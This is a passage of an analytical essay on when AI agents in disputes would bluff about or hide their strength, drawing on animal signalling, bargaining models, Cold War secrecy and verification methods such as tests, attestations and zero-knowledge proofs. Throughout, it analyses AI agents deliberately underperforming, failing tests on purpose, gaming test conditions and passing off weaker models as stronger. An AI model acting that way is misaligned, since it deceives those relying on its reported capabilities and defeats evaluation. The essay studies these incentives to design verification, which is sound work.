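Biologists could easily overlook deliberate sandbagging, because a strong animal acting weak looks like a weak animal. To detect it, they would have to measure strength separately and show that the animal held back when doing so benefited it. The crayfish studies measured grip, and some animals were stronger than their claws suggested, but nothing indicated that they were trying to hide their strength.

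The lack of animal examples is therefore poor evidence that AI agents would not sandbag. An agent can lose a practice hearing on purpose because it expects a more valuable dispute next month. To do this, it must plan ahead and control its own performance, but a crab needs neither ability to bluff with a regrown claw.

### What carries over to AI agents

Of the things that keep animal signals honest, physical limits apply least to AI agents. A toad's size limits how deep it can croak, but an AI agent can pass off a stronger system's work as its own. Even in a live test, a rival that sees only the answers cannot be sure which system wrote them.

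In this respect, AI agents resemble crustaceans more than toads. An agent's interface hides its model as a shell hides muscle, and an agent whose operator has put a cheaper model behind a familiar name is like a crab with a regrown claw. A rival that judges the agent by its name or fluent writing could be misled as easily as a crab that judges an opponent by claw length. Unlike the crab, the rival can ask to inspect the system or see proof of what it can do.

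How often animals bluff is also weak evidence of how often AI agents would. A mantis shrimp can make an empty threat of this kind only in the days after it moults, and a fiddler crab can bluff with a regrown claw only after losing the original. The proportion of crabs with regrown claws, 7.4%, therefore depends on how often crabs lose claws as well as on how well bluffing works. An AI agent could exaggerate its strength in any dispute where it expected to gain from doing so. If nothing penalised this, bluffing could become far more common among AI agents than in any of these species.

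The effect of testing does carry over to AI agents. Weak male *Cherax destructor* gained less from large claws than weak females did, apparently because males fought more. Tests that are easy to run should limit bluffing between AI agents in a similar way, and could work better, because an agent that asks for a demonstration does not risk injury. This applies mainly to contests that agents can rehearse safely, such as arbitration. If the only convincing test of an ability would be a real attack, agents are more like slender crayfish, which settle most disputes by display and often misjudge each other's strength.

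Repeated meetings could help AI agents judge their rivals more than they help animals. A mantis shrimp learns about a rival from its own fights, but thousands of copies of an agent could share a record of all their disputes with that rival. Both kinds of record can go out of date without warning, because a mantis shrimp weakened by moulting presumably smells much as it did before, and an agent can keep its name when its operator switches it to a weaker model. The mantis shrimp recovers its strength within days, but the operator can keep using the weaker model for as long as the old reputation lasts.

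Punishment would need similar continuity. A wasp with a false badge suffers the attacks itself. If an operator can delete an exposed agent and start another under a new name, the penalty has to fall on the operator to discourage the next bluff.

AI agents also lack the long history behind animal signals. Over many generations, selection has shaped both how toads croak and how their rivals respond. AI agents have had only a few years to adapt to each other, and developers can change how an agent presents itself faster than its rivals can learn to interpret it. Developers could partly make up for this by training agents against many simulated bluffers. But a long history does not guarantee good detection, since fiddler crabs still cannot recognise a regrown claw by sight.

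Selection would also favour different traits in AI agents than in crabs. A crab that bluffs badly may lose its burrow and with it the chance to mate, whereas an AI agent that bluffs badly loses its client's money, and people decide whether to retrain, replace or reuse it. If people keep the agents that win the most disputes without asking how those agents won, they could unintentionally spread successful bluffing.

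## When it pays to exaggerate strength and when to hide it

Bluffing can spread only so far, because rivals have more reason to challenge claims of strength when more weak agents make them. Sandbagging, or hiding strength, has a similar limit because strong agents can hide only among weak ones. Both limits depend on what rivals can do when they suspect deception and what they would lose by doing it.

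### How much bluffing an equilibrium can hold

In the data-centre dispute, suppose a rival gains 10 by challenging a bluffer, loses 5 by challenging an agent that really is strong, and gets 0 by backing down. If b is the share of displays that are bluffs, a challenge is worth, on average,

10 × b − 5 × (1 − b)

This is zero when b is 1/3, the share in the introductory example, where half of all agents were strong and half of the weak ones bluffed.

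The bluffers' payoffs determine how often rivals challenge displays of strength. If a weak agent gains 10 from an unchallenged bluff and loses 10 when a rival calls it, bluffing breaks even on average when rivals challenge half of all displays. Strong agents then have to fight after half of their truthful displays.

Harsher penalties alone would not make weak agents bluff less here, because rivals would respond by checking less. If a bluffer lost 30 instead of 10 when challenged, bluffing would break even when rivals challenged only a quarter of displays. The share of bluffs would stay at a third, because the rivals' own payoffs had not changed. A harsher penalty reduces bluffing only if something keeps the checks going. For example, with the penalty at 30, each bluff would lose 10 on average if a trading platform always tested half of all displays.

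Changing the rival's loss from challenging a strong agent does change the amount of bluffing.

| Loss from challenging a strong agent | Share of displays that are bluffs | Share of weak agents that bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 44% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |

When a rival would lose 10 by challenging a strong agent, every weak agent bluffs, so a display carries no information. Above 10, rivals never challenge anyone, although half of the agents they back away from are weak. Bluffing should therefore be rare between agents that can test each other in a mock hearing, and common where the only test is a ruinous fight, as when an intruder faces a mantis shrimp.

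Weak agents can also bluff more safely when more agents are strong, because rivals in this model weigh the odds before deciding whether to fight. If only a quarter of agents were strong, a sixth of the weak ones could bluff before rivals began to challenge. If two-thirds were strong, all the weak ones could. In Enquist's model, by contrast, strong agents discouraged bluffing because they fought every agent that claimed to be strong.

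### Feigning weakness in a crisis

In late November 1950, American commanders in Korea estimated that their force of over 440,000 faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea, and their counter-attack defeated the offensive. Slantchev (2010) asks in *Feigning Weakness* why China hid an army that might have deterred the advance if the Americans had seen it.

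In his model, A demands a share of a prize and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, the two sides fight, but B can first spend resources preparing, which is worthwhile only if A is strong. A strong A would like B to think it is strong during the bargaining but weak during the fight, and it can influence B's belief only through a single demand.

A worked case shows how this plays out. Fighting costs each side 0.1, and preparing costs B another 0.15. A strong A wins with probability 0.8 if B is unprepared and 0.5 if B is prepared. For a weak A, the figures are 0.3 and 0.25. Preparing therefore saves B 0.3 against a strong A and 0.05 against a weak one, and it breaks even when the chance that A is strong is

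(0.15 − 0.05) ÷ (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.4

If B initially thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, there is an equilibrium in which a weak A always demands 0.6. A strong A demands 0.75 a third of the time and otherwise imitates a weak A by demanding 0.6. B accepts 0.6 because, after seeing that demand, it thinks there is only a 40% chance that A is strong. When A demands 0.75, B refuses 43% of the time and prepares before fighting. A strong A expects 0.6 from either demand, because the risk of fighting a prepared B offsets the gain from demanding more.

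B always accepts the modest demand in this case, so sandbagging leads to a peaceful settlement. Sandbagging can also be a trap. A strong A may expect to get more from fighting even a prepared B than from having the modest demand accepted. It then makes the demand only because B will sometimes refuse and fight unprepared. Slantchev shows that this condition is easier to meet when fighting causes smaller losses. If disputes between AI agents cause only small losses, they could therefore encourage this kind of trap.

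The share of strong agents that sandbag is

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

where p is B's initial estimate of the chance that A is strong, and t is the 0.4 at which preparing breaks even. With p at 0.5, two-thirds of strong agents sandbag. With p at 0.8, only a sixth do, because there are fewer weak agents to hide among. (The article's prose describes this effect the other way round, but the formula is clear.)

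Sandbagging also becomes rarer as surprise becomes more valuable, because a rival that knows how much a surprise would hurt takes precautions on slight suspicion. If a strong A won 90% of fights against an unprepared B, B would prepare whenever it thought there was more than a 29% chance that A was strong. The share of strong agents that sandbag would then fall from 67% to 40%.

Slantchev also argues that democracies are at a disadvantage in crises because open debate reveals whether their leaders are willing to fight. In the worked case, if strong agents never copied the modest demand, a weak A would get 0.4 instead of 0.6, and B would have to refuse the high demand at least 58% of the time to stop weak agents from making it. This disadvantage of openness need not apply to AI agents that can inspect each other. If B could see for itself that A was strong, it would have no reason to refuse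 0.75, so inspection would help a strong A and hurt only a weak one.

A second version of the model lets both sides choose how much effort to put in. Suppose effort costs A and B the same. If B knows this, each wins half the time, and A gains 0.25 of the prize after subtracting the cost of its effort. If B instead thinks there is an even chance that A is too weak to put up a fight, B tries less hard and A gains 0.44. A then expects to win two-thirds of the time. B also expects to win two-thirds of the time, because it counts the chance that A is weak.

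This is mutual optimism that A has created on purpose. Unlike the players in the dice game, A cannot learn much from its rival's confidence, because A knows that it caused that confidence.

Slantchev does not claim that the model fully explains Korea. China's leaders hesitated for a long time, and by November the United States may have been impossible to deter anyway. But the case shows that an observer can err badly by assuming that an opponent that sends no costly signal is weak.

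### Discouraging a rival or lulling it

Strength can also make a rival give up. In *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2018) model a contest between an incumbent whose talent everyone knows and a newcomer whose talent is private. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each unit of effort is easier for a more talented competitor. Before the contest, the newcomer can spend resources on a display that reveals its talent.

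If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs the incumbent 1 and the newcomer c, an incumbent that knows c will exert c ÷ (1 + c)² units of effort.

| Newcomer's cost per unit of effort | Incumbent's effort |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.204 |
| 0.8 | 0.247 |
| 1 | 0.250 |
| 1.5 | 0.240 |

The incumbent tries hardest against an equal and eases off against anyone much better or much worse. A newcomer with a cost of 0.8 is better than the incumbent but would rather pass for one with a cost of 1.5. A newcomer with a cost of 0.4 does best when the incumbent knows the newcomer's true cost. If the only other type of newcomer has a cost of 1.5, a talented newcomer reveals its strength only if its own cost is below 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

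Denter and colleagues illustrate this with a mystery entrant in a high-school swimming meet. If the entrant is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion long past his prime, he should keep his name secret, because the others would train harder to beat him if they knew. If he is Michael Phelps, he should leak his name, because they would see little point in trying.

A very weak newcomer would also like to reveal its weakness, since the incumbent would then relax. It cannot do so credibly, because a more talented newcomer could copy any such display with less sacrifice. AI agents would have the same difficulty proving weakness, because a strong agent can fail almost any test on purpose.

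When an exceptional newcomer displays its strength, the incumbent also gains, because it stops wasting effort on a contest it will probably lose. If there are only two types of newcomer, the incumbent benefits from learning which type it faces whenever a talented newcomer benefits from revealing it, and otherwise does better not knowing. An AI agent might therefore have good reason not to ask a rival for a demonstration, even if the demonstration would use none of the agent's own resources.

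Whoever runs a contest may have different priorities from the competitors. Denter and colleagues find that discouraging displays of strength raises total effort but makes the better competitor less likely to win. A firm that sets several agents to compete on a task could get more work out of them by hiding each agent's record from the others. If it mainly wants to find the best agent, it should let them display their strength.

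The two models reach different conclusions about revealing strength because they give the rival different options. In Slantchev's model, preparing helps the rival most against a strong opponent, so evidence of strength prompts it to prepare. In Denter and colleagues' model, evidence of great strength discourages the rival from trying harder, because extra effort makes the least difference against an exceptional opponent. In the data-centre dispute, an agent that revealed a slightly better case would probably provoke its rival into paying for more copies. An agent that revealed an overwhelming case might persuade the rival to settle, as long as the rival could not use what it learned to prepare an answer.

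Exceptional agents sometimes don't need to demonstrate their strength. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) models a case where receivers also have some other, imperfect information about each sender. Medium types then signal to distinguish themselves from low types, while high types can rely on the other information and send nothing. An agent running a famous model might therefore skip the work samples. In the introductory example, silence proved weakness only because every strong agent demonstrated its strength. Silence is much harder to interpret when some strong agents sandbag or are too well known to need to signal.

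### Abilities that lose value once shown

Some abilities work only if the other side doesn't know about them. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over something worth 1, and A has a secret attack that would win it with probability 0.8. If A reveals the attack, B can defend against it, and A's chance falls to 0.5. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so a surprise attack is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A. If A reveals the attack, B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a fight and won't settle for less, which leaves A with at most 0.6. A therefore does better by keeping the attack secret and using it.

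At the true odds, any settlement that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9 would have been better for both sides than a fight. But A cannot tell B the odds without changing them. A would need a way to prove how strong the attack is without revealing how to stop it.

A keeps the secret because revealing it would lower its chance of winning by 0.3, more than the 0.2 that the two sides together would save by not fighting. If each side would save only 0.01 by not fighting, a drop of more than 0.02 would be enough to keep A silent. But if B had not yet defended itself and would have to spend 0.15 to do so, it would concede up to 0.75 to avoid both the defence and the fight, and A would do better by revealing the attack.

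States must choose whether to show or hide their strength when they have what Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after an enemy learns of it, but a technique for disabling missiles may not. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret. After the Soviets learned of it from a spy ring, they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

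When deciding whether to reveal an ability, Green and Long suggest asking whether it is unique and how easily the opponent could counter it. They contrast two cases from the 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans had good reason to hide it. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to gather such intelligence, and changing the communications would have been expensive for the Soviets.

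*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a later article by Green and Long, reaches a similar conclusion about long peacetime rivalries. It argues that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. The supporting case is again Cold War submarine hunting, so the evidence comes from a small number of decisions by two superpowers.

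A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them misleading details. In 1988 the CIA saw no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure may also provoke competitors to spend money on defences against something they only partly understand.

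Secrecy has military drawbacks too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. An AI agent might avoid this by rehearsing in a private simulation, although the simulation could differ from the rival's real systems.

Cyber weapons are an extreme case, because software flaws are often easy to repair. Holmes distinguishes a capability from the tool that carries it out. Here the capability is being able to keep finding flaws, and each flaw is a tool, so an agent with that capability can reveal one flaw as proof and keep the rest secret. An agent that knows of ten equally useful flaws would lose about a tenth of its advantage by revealing one, unless the demonstration prompted its rival to strengthen its other defenses, while an agent that knows of only one would lose its whole advantage.

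This secrecy also helps weak agents bluff. A weak agent can claim to have a devastating attack but refuse to prove it, saying that proof would ruin the attack. A strong agent would give the same reason. Green and Long expect an adversary to disbelieve such claims, which protects it from bluffs but leaves it exposed when a claim is true.

### A capability announced without its details

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

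Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that such a claim is very easy to check when the attack runs in a few hours, as it did against a weaker version of HAWK. Anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. Readers cannot check the December statement this way or tell from it how powerful the attacks are. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

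Readers still have reason to believe the announcement. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which would be a strange expense if they doubted the findings. They also want much the same thing as most of their audience, which is for defenders to upgrade. Rivals in a dispute would have less reason to believe each other.

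Withholding the method does not preserve these attacks for long, because defenders can switch to the newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses, without learning what the weaknesses are. That suits the companies, but it would be a problem for an agent that wanted to keep such an attack for later use. If a general defence already exists, announcing an ability can prompt defenders to adopt that defence and make the ability useless.

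### One meeting or many, partners or attackers

Bluffing is riskier when agents meet repeatedly, because an agent that meets a rival only once has no reputation to protect. But repeated meetings also create new reasons to sandbag. Suppose an agent deliberately loses a dispute worth 1, so its rival doesn't prepare for a later one worth 10. If this raises the agent's chance of winning the later dispute from 0.5 to 0.8, it gains 3 on average and gives up at most 1. The tactic should work only once against each rival, or only once in total if rivals share records.

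A reputation for strength can also attract partners. In Holmes's account, states display weapons partly because people side with likely winners. Cold War Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive even though the weapons hidden inside their hulls were better. In the secret-attack example, A expected 0.7 from silence and 0.6 from disclosure. If disclosure also attracted a partner worth 0.2 to A, the expected payoff from disclosure would rise to 0.8, and A would do better to reveal the attack. A weak agent can also attract partners by bluffing if they hire agents without testing them.

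Whether an agent should exaggerate or hide its strength can depend on how attackers choose their targets. If they look for easy victims, a weak agent has a reason to bluff and a strong one has a reason to prove its strength. If they single out the most dangerous competitor, or form a coalition against it, the strong agent should hide what it can do. A mixed audience makes the choice harder, because a demonstration meant for a client may also reach a rival.

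The table gives the tendency under each condition when the others do not point the other way.

| Condition | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting, and claims are costly to challenge | Bluffs | Displays, unless the rival would use the warning to prepare |
| Many meetings, with a lasting identity and record | Candid | Candid, but may sandbag in a small dispute before a large one |
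| Strength attracts partners | Bluffs if they do not test it | Candid |
| Strength attracts attackers | Candid | Sandbags |
| Weakness attracts attackers | Bluffs | Candid |
| Showing an ability destroys it | Bluffs, with an excuse for refusing proof | Sandbags, unless disclosure brings a larger gain |
| Showing an ability leaves it intact | Candid if rivals can demand proof cheaply | Candid if far ahead, sandbags if only slightly ahead |

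## Proving an ability through tests, inspection and cryptography

When an agent can prove its strength, a rival can believe the claim without trusting the agent. Economists call it verifiable disclosure when a sender reveals evidence that it could have withheld but not forged. Once agents can do this, an agent's silence is also informative.

### Why silence can reveal weakness

Suppose agents of strength 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. Each wants its rival to think it is as strong as possible, and each can prove its strength without giving anything up. If all of them kept silent, a rival would treat each one as if it had the average strength, 2, so an agent of strength 3 would do better to disclose. The rival would then know that a silent agent is a 1 or a 2, which gives an agent of strength 2 a reason to disclose as well.

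| Strengths among silent agents | Average | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | Strength 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Strength 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of apples who may label a box vaguely but not falsely. Buyers who read "at least six apples" conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best to reveal everything in response.

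Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews other work in which unravelling fails because disclosure is costly or because the receiver does not know whether the sender has any proof to give. If half of all agents in the example could not prove their strength, silent agents would have an average strength of 1.75 instead of 1. A weak agent could then stay silent and pass as one that has no proof.

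A rival may also have time to look at only part of the evidence. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman shows the best ones. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact shown. Similarly, a rival that receives five work samples from an agent with a hundred should assume that the other 95 are no better than the worst of the five.

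### Why an agent cannot prove that it is weak

Solving a problem proves that an agent can do at least that much, but failing proves very little, because a strong agent can fail on purpose. For example, an agent of strength 3 can show that its strength is at least 3, but no test result can show that an agent's strength is at most 1.

This matters when agents gain by looking weak, for example because a rival would prepare for a strong opponent. Unravelling would then have to start with the weakest agent proving that it is weak, which it cannot do because stronger agents can fail in the same way. If all three types fail the test, the rival still faces an average strength of 2. Demanding proof therefore works against bluffing but not sandbagging.

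### Tests with known answers

The simplest proof is a test. Suppose a rival sends an agent ten problems it already knows the answers to, and requires at least eight correct answers. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, and one that is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance. If the rival thought it was equally likely to be facing either agent, a pass raises the probability that it is facing the better one to 85%. With 40 problems and the same pass mark of 80%, the better agent has a 98% chance of passing and the weaker one has a 0.6% chance.

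If every agent tried its best, failing the ten-problem test would lower the chance that the agent is the better one to 8%. If the better agents deliberately failed half of their tests, a failure would lower the chance only to 39%. A pass would raise it to 74% instead of 85%, because weaker agents that got lucky would make up a larger share of the passes.

The rival must also control how the agent takes the test. A weak agent that could take four different versions and report only its best score would pass 52% of the time. An agent that saw the problems in advance could get the answers from a stronger system.

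### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

A weak agent may struggle to set a test for a strong one, since it has to know the answers. Some problems avoid this because their answers are much easier to check than to find. An RSA number, for example, is the product of two large primes, and some encryption relies on those primes being hard to recover. Anyone given the primes can check them almost instantly by multiplying them.

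Correct factors prove that somebody solved the problem, but not how. They would look the same if a person had written all the code or the search had taken ten times as much computing power. Machine-checked mathematical proofs have the same limitation. A program such as Lean can confirm every step, so a rival only has to check that the theorem is the one it asked for. But the proof does not show who found it or how many attempts failed first.

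A deadline limits how an agent could have produced its answer. If a rival sends a new problem and demands the answer within an hour, the agent cannot have worked on it for months. But it could have used a thousand machines for that hour, and the rival would want to know whether the agent could afford them throughout a long dispute.

Once an agent publishes a solution, others can present it as their own. *NIZKCTF* (2017) describes a hacking contest that addresses this. To show that it has solved a challenge, a team produces two digital signatures, one with its own secret key and one with the challenge's secret key. Observers can check the signatures but cannot extract either key from them, so they learn which team has the solution without learning what it is. This protects the solution only if the challenge's key is too hard to find by trying every possibility.

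Many abilities have no test of this kind. No program can confirm that a legal argument will persuade an arbitrator, so the agents in the data-centre dispute would have to rely on mock hearings or their records.

### Agent cards and the market for lemons

Agents that hire each other already publish descriptions of their skills. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets software list tools that an agent can use, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish a card listing its skills. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that these listings explain how to call a skill but have no field for how often the result is correct, what evidence supports the claimed skill or when the claim expires. As a result, a reliable agent can publish the same card as an unreliable one.

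Mittal compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so they pay an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality falls. Suppose half of all agents are right 92% of the time and half 55% of the time. A caller (an agent looking for help) that cannot tell them apart will expect each to be right 73.5% of the time. The better agents earn nothing extra for their reliability, so their operators have no reason to keep paying for it.

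In Mittal's simulation, which uses those two levels of reliability, the share of providers investing in quality fell from half to almost zero within a few rounds. The simulation contains no language models, and Mittal set each provider's reliability and the rules it followed, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it on real agents.

Mittal proposes a "trust layer" above the existing protocols. An agent's card would state, for example, that it summarises a certain kind of contract clause correctly about 91% of the time, and would give the benchmark, the date, the model version and an expiry date. Callers could check the claim with their own test tasks. They could also rely on an attestation, a signed statement from an independent tester, which would save each caller from repeating the same tests. The layer would also record how each agent's later work turned out.

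The layer works only if overclaiming costs an agent more than the agent gains from it. Suppose that passing for a reliable agent is worth 10, and that a reliable agent pays 2 for an attestation. Mittal proves that the attestation distinguishes reliable agents from unreliable ones if an unreliable agent would have to pay more than 10 for the same attestation. In the simulation, most providers overclaimed when the cost was lower than the gain, and almost none did when it was higher.

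Reputation can supply part of this cost. Mittal estimates the value an overclaimer eventually loses as

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × p × g

Here g is the gain from overclaiming in each period, p is the chance per period that callers catch it, and δ is how much the agent values the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 and p is 0.1, the loss is 0.9 times g, so reputation alone would not quite deter the agent. The loss is close to zero for an agent that can return under a new name.

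A bond can make false claims more expensive still. Mittal suggests that testers, and optionally agents, put up money that they forfeit if a claim turns out to be false. If audits catch one false claim in five, and an agent gains 10 from a false claim whether or not it is caught, the bond must exceed 50 to make false claims unprofitable on average. Honest agents get their money back, so a bond can deter bluffing at little cost to them.

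Grossman shows that warranties can have a similar effect when buyers cannot measure quality but can see whether a product breaks down. If an agent offers a warranty that pays 10 for each wrong answer, the warranty costs it an average of 1 per task if it is right 90% of the time, and 4 if it is right 60% of the time. Warranties are less useful between opponents. If an agent promised to pay its rival 10 whenever the rival beat it in arbitration, the rival would have a new reason to go to arbitration.

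An agent might bribe an independent tester. Mittal proposes that testers publish their test, random seed and results in a permanent log so that others can repeat the work. This could expose invented results, but not a tester that chose tests favouring its client. Mittal concedes that the approach is weaker when a test is private or nobody can reproduce its results. The layer would cancel old evidence when a provider reported a new model version. However, a provider could substitute a cheaper model without changing the version number, and callers would find out only when its results got worse.

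### Proving an exploit without revealing it

Tests and records reveal something about how an agent works, which is a problem if its ability depends on secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof lets one side convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the evidence.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) uses such proofs to show that someone has a working software exploit, an input that triggers a flaw in a program. Both sides have the program, but only the prover has the exploit. The paper's tool translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary processor and then into a circuit, a large set of logical checks. The circuit accepts an input only if the processor, correctly running the program on that input, triggers a flaw of a stated kind, such as writing outside the program's allotted memory. The prover enters the exploit secretly, and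 a cryptographic protocol convinces the other side that the circuit accepted it.

Cuéllar and colleagues produced proofs for known flaws in old versions of two graphics libraries and for Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that leaked private data. Heartbleed required a new kind of check, because standard tools for detecting leaks sometimes flag harmless programs, and a proof has to show that a leak really happens. They designed a check that would miss some leaks but not report false ones.

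Similar proofs could work on blockchains. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains how someone could prove that a secret series of transactions would drain funds, for example. Observers would see only short digital fingerprints of the blockchain's state before and after the transactions.

A zero-knowledge proof partly solves the earlier problem of the secret attack, which A preferred to hide because B could defend against it once B knew the details. The proof hides the method, but B still learns which program has a flaw and can search it or switch it off. If each side loses 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins, A gains from giving the proof only if its chance of winning stays above 0.6 after B sees the proof. If that chance fell to 0.7, for example, A could get up to 0.8 in a settlement, compared with the 0.7 it expects from a surprise attack.

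The proof also covers only one exploit against one version of a program. It does not show whether A found or bought the exploit, or whether A has nine more. If B's system differs from the program in the proof, the exploit might not work against it.

Errors in the software that checks the proofs can also make them unreliable. *00* (Nguyen, 2022) describes a flaw in one implementation of a zero-knowledge system that let an attacker forge a proof that every verifier would accept. Two agents that rely on the same faulty checker could both be certain of a false claim.

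Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover an agent's own software. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that proves a secret program meets a public specification. It could in principle show that a program always responds to a request, or never takes a forbidden action. But the methods require a program written as a map of its possible states or as a set of simple linear rules, and language models aren't written in either form.

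### Proving which model ran

A rival that has tested one model needs to know that it will face the same model in the dispute. In principle, an agent could publish a digital fingerprint of its model and then give a zero-knowledge proof that this model produced each answer. The proof would have to cover all the arithmetic behind the answer, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. The imaginary processor in *Cheesecloth*, for instance, has no built-in support for floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks normally use.

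Special hardware could do this with less computation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a proposed security processor that would attach to an AI chip and produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. They consider its use in agreements between states, but agents could use the same claims to show that an operator had not substituted another model.

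The rival would then have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect that existing commercial designs would often not be secure enough, and that states would worry about hidden backdoors. Among other solutions, they suggest that two blocs that distrust each other each build a security processor for the device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest taking some finished devices apart. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

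Such hardware can prove what ran on a particular chip, but not that the operator has no other chips. Aarne and Petrie list secretly stockpiling chips that lack the security processor as one of the main ways to evade the system, and propose registering chips and data centres to counter this. In the data-centre dispute, an agent could prove that it was running at least fifty copies, but to prove that it was running only one, it would have to account for all the computing power its client could use.

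### Inspection on agreed conditions

Agents could also let each other inspect their source code. But inspection may reveal more than an agent's strength, and this can prevent a settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how with an example that adds a hidden weak point to Slantchev and Tarar's model of war.

In the earlier version of that bargaining problem, B gambles by offering 0.3, which a weak A accepts and a strong A refuses, because a strong A expects 0.7 from fighting. Now suppose A also has a weak point in one of two places. If B attacks the right place, B gains 0.2 and A loses 0.3, but if B attacks the wrong place, B loses 0.3. B will not attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.05 on average. If A lets B inspect it, B will see A's strength and the weak point. A strong A would then get an offer of 0.7 but lose 0.3 to the attack, so it would rather refuse inspection and fight.

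DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side commits to a program that reads the other's program before determining what to reveal and what to do. The programs could both include terms that give a strong A 0.75 and a weak A 0.35, and require B to leave the weak point alone. A's program lets B inspect A only if B's program is bound by these terms. B's program keeps to the terms only if A's program discloses A's true type and accepts the matching share. If either side's program detects that the other does not comply, that side reveals nothing and fights.

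| | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong A | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weak A | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B, at even odds | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Everyone gains because the strong A and B no longer fight. The general theorem is that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least what it could secure for itself while the others punished it. These outcomes include all those in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. Without verifiable disclosure, many of these outcomes would fail because agents would lie about their types.

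In the basic version, each program cooperates only with the exact program it expects, so a small difference in code could lead to conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed programs that simulate each other and cooperate if the other would. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating unconditionally. If that probability is 1%, a program that cheats can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

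The theorem assumes that the agents can make binding commitments, read each other's commitments and disclose their types in a way they cannot fake. It also assumes that they share a source of randomness and aim for the same agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough or able to commit firmly enough to meet these conditions, and presented the result as an ideal standard.

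Showing a rival an agent's code could reveal the secret the agreement is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, both agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed computer system. The copies would inspect each other and report only what both agents' programs allowed, and the system would delete everything if a copy tried to send out more.

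### Whether the copy is genuine

An agent that receives source code or a copy needs to know that what it received matches the agent it will face. A digital signature shows who sent a file, but not that the sender is running it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle. In the earlier *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) responded to the objection that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might hand over a fake copy. They agreed that the case for optimism can be overstated. They thought it plausible that AGIs would verify copies in ways people cannot foresee, but added that AGIs might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

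A trusted third party could run both agents on its own machines and confirm which code each was running. This would require a neutral party, which DiGiovanni and Clifton's proposal is meant to avoid. The check also would not reveal copies of the agents running elsewhere.

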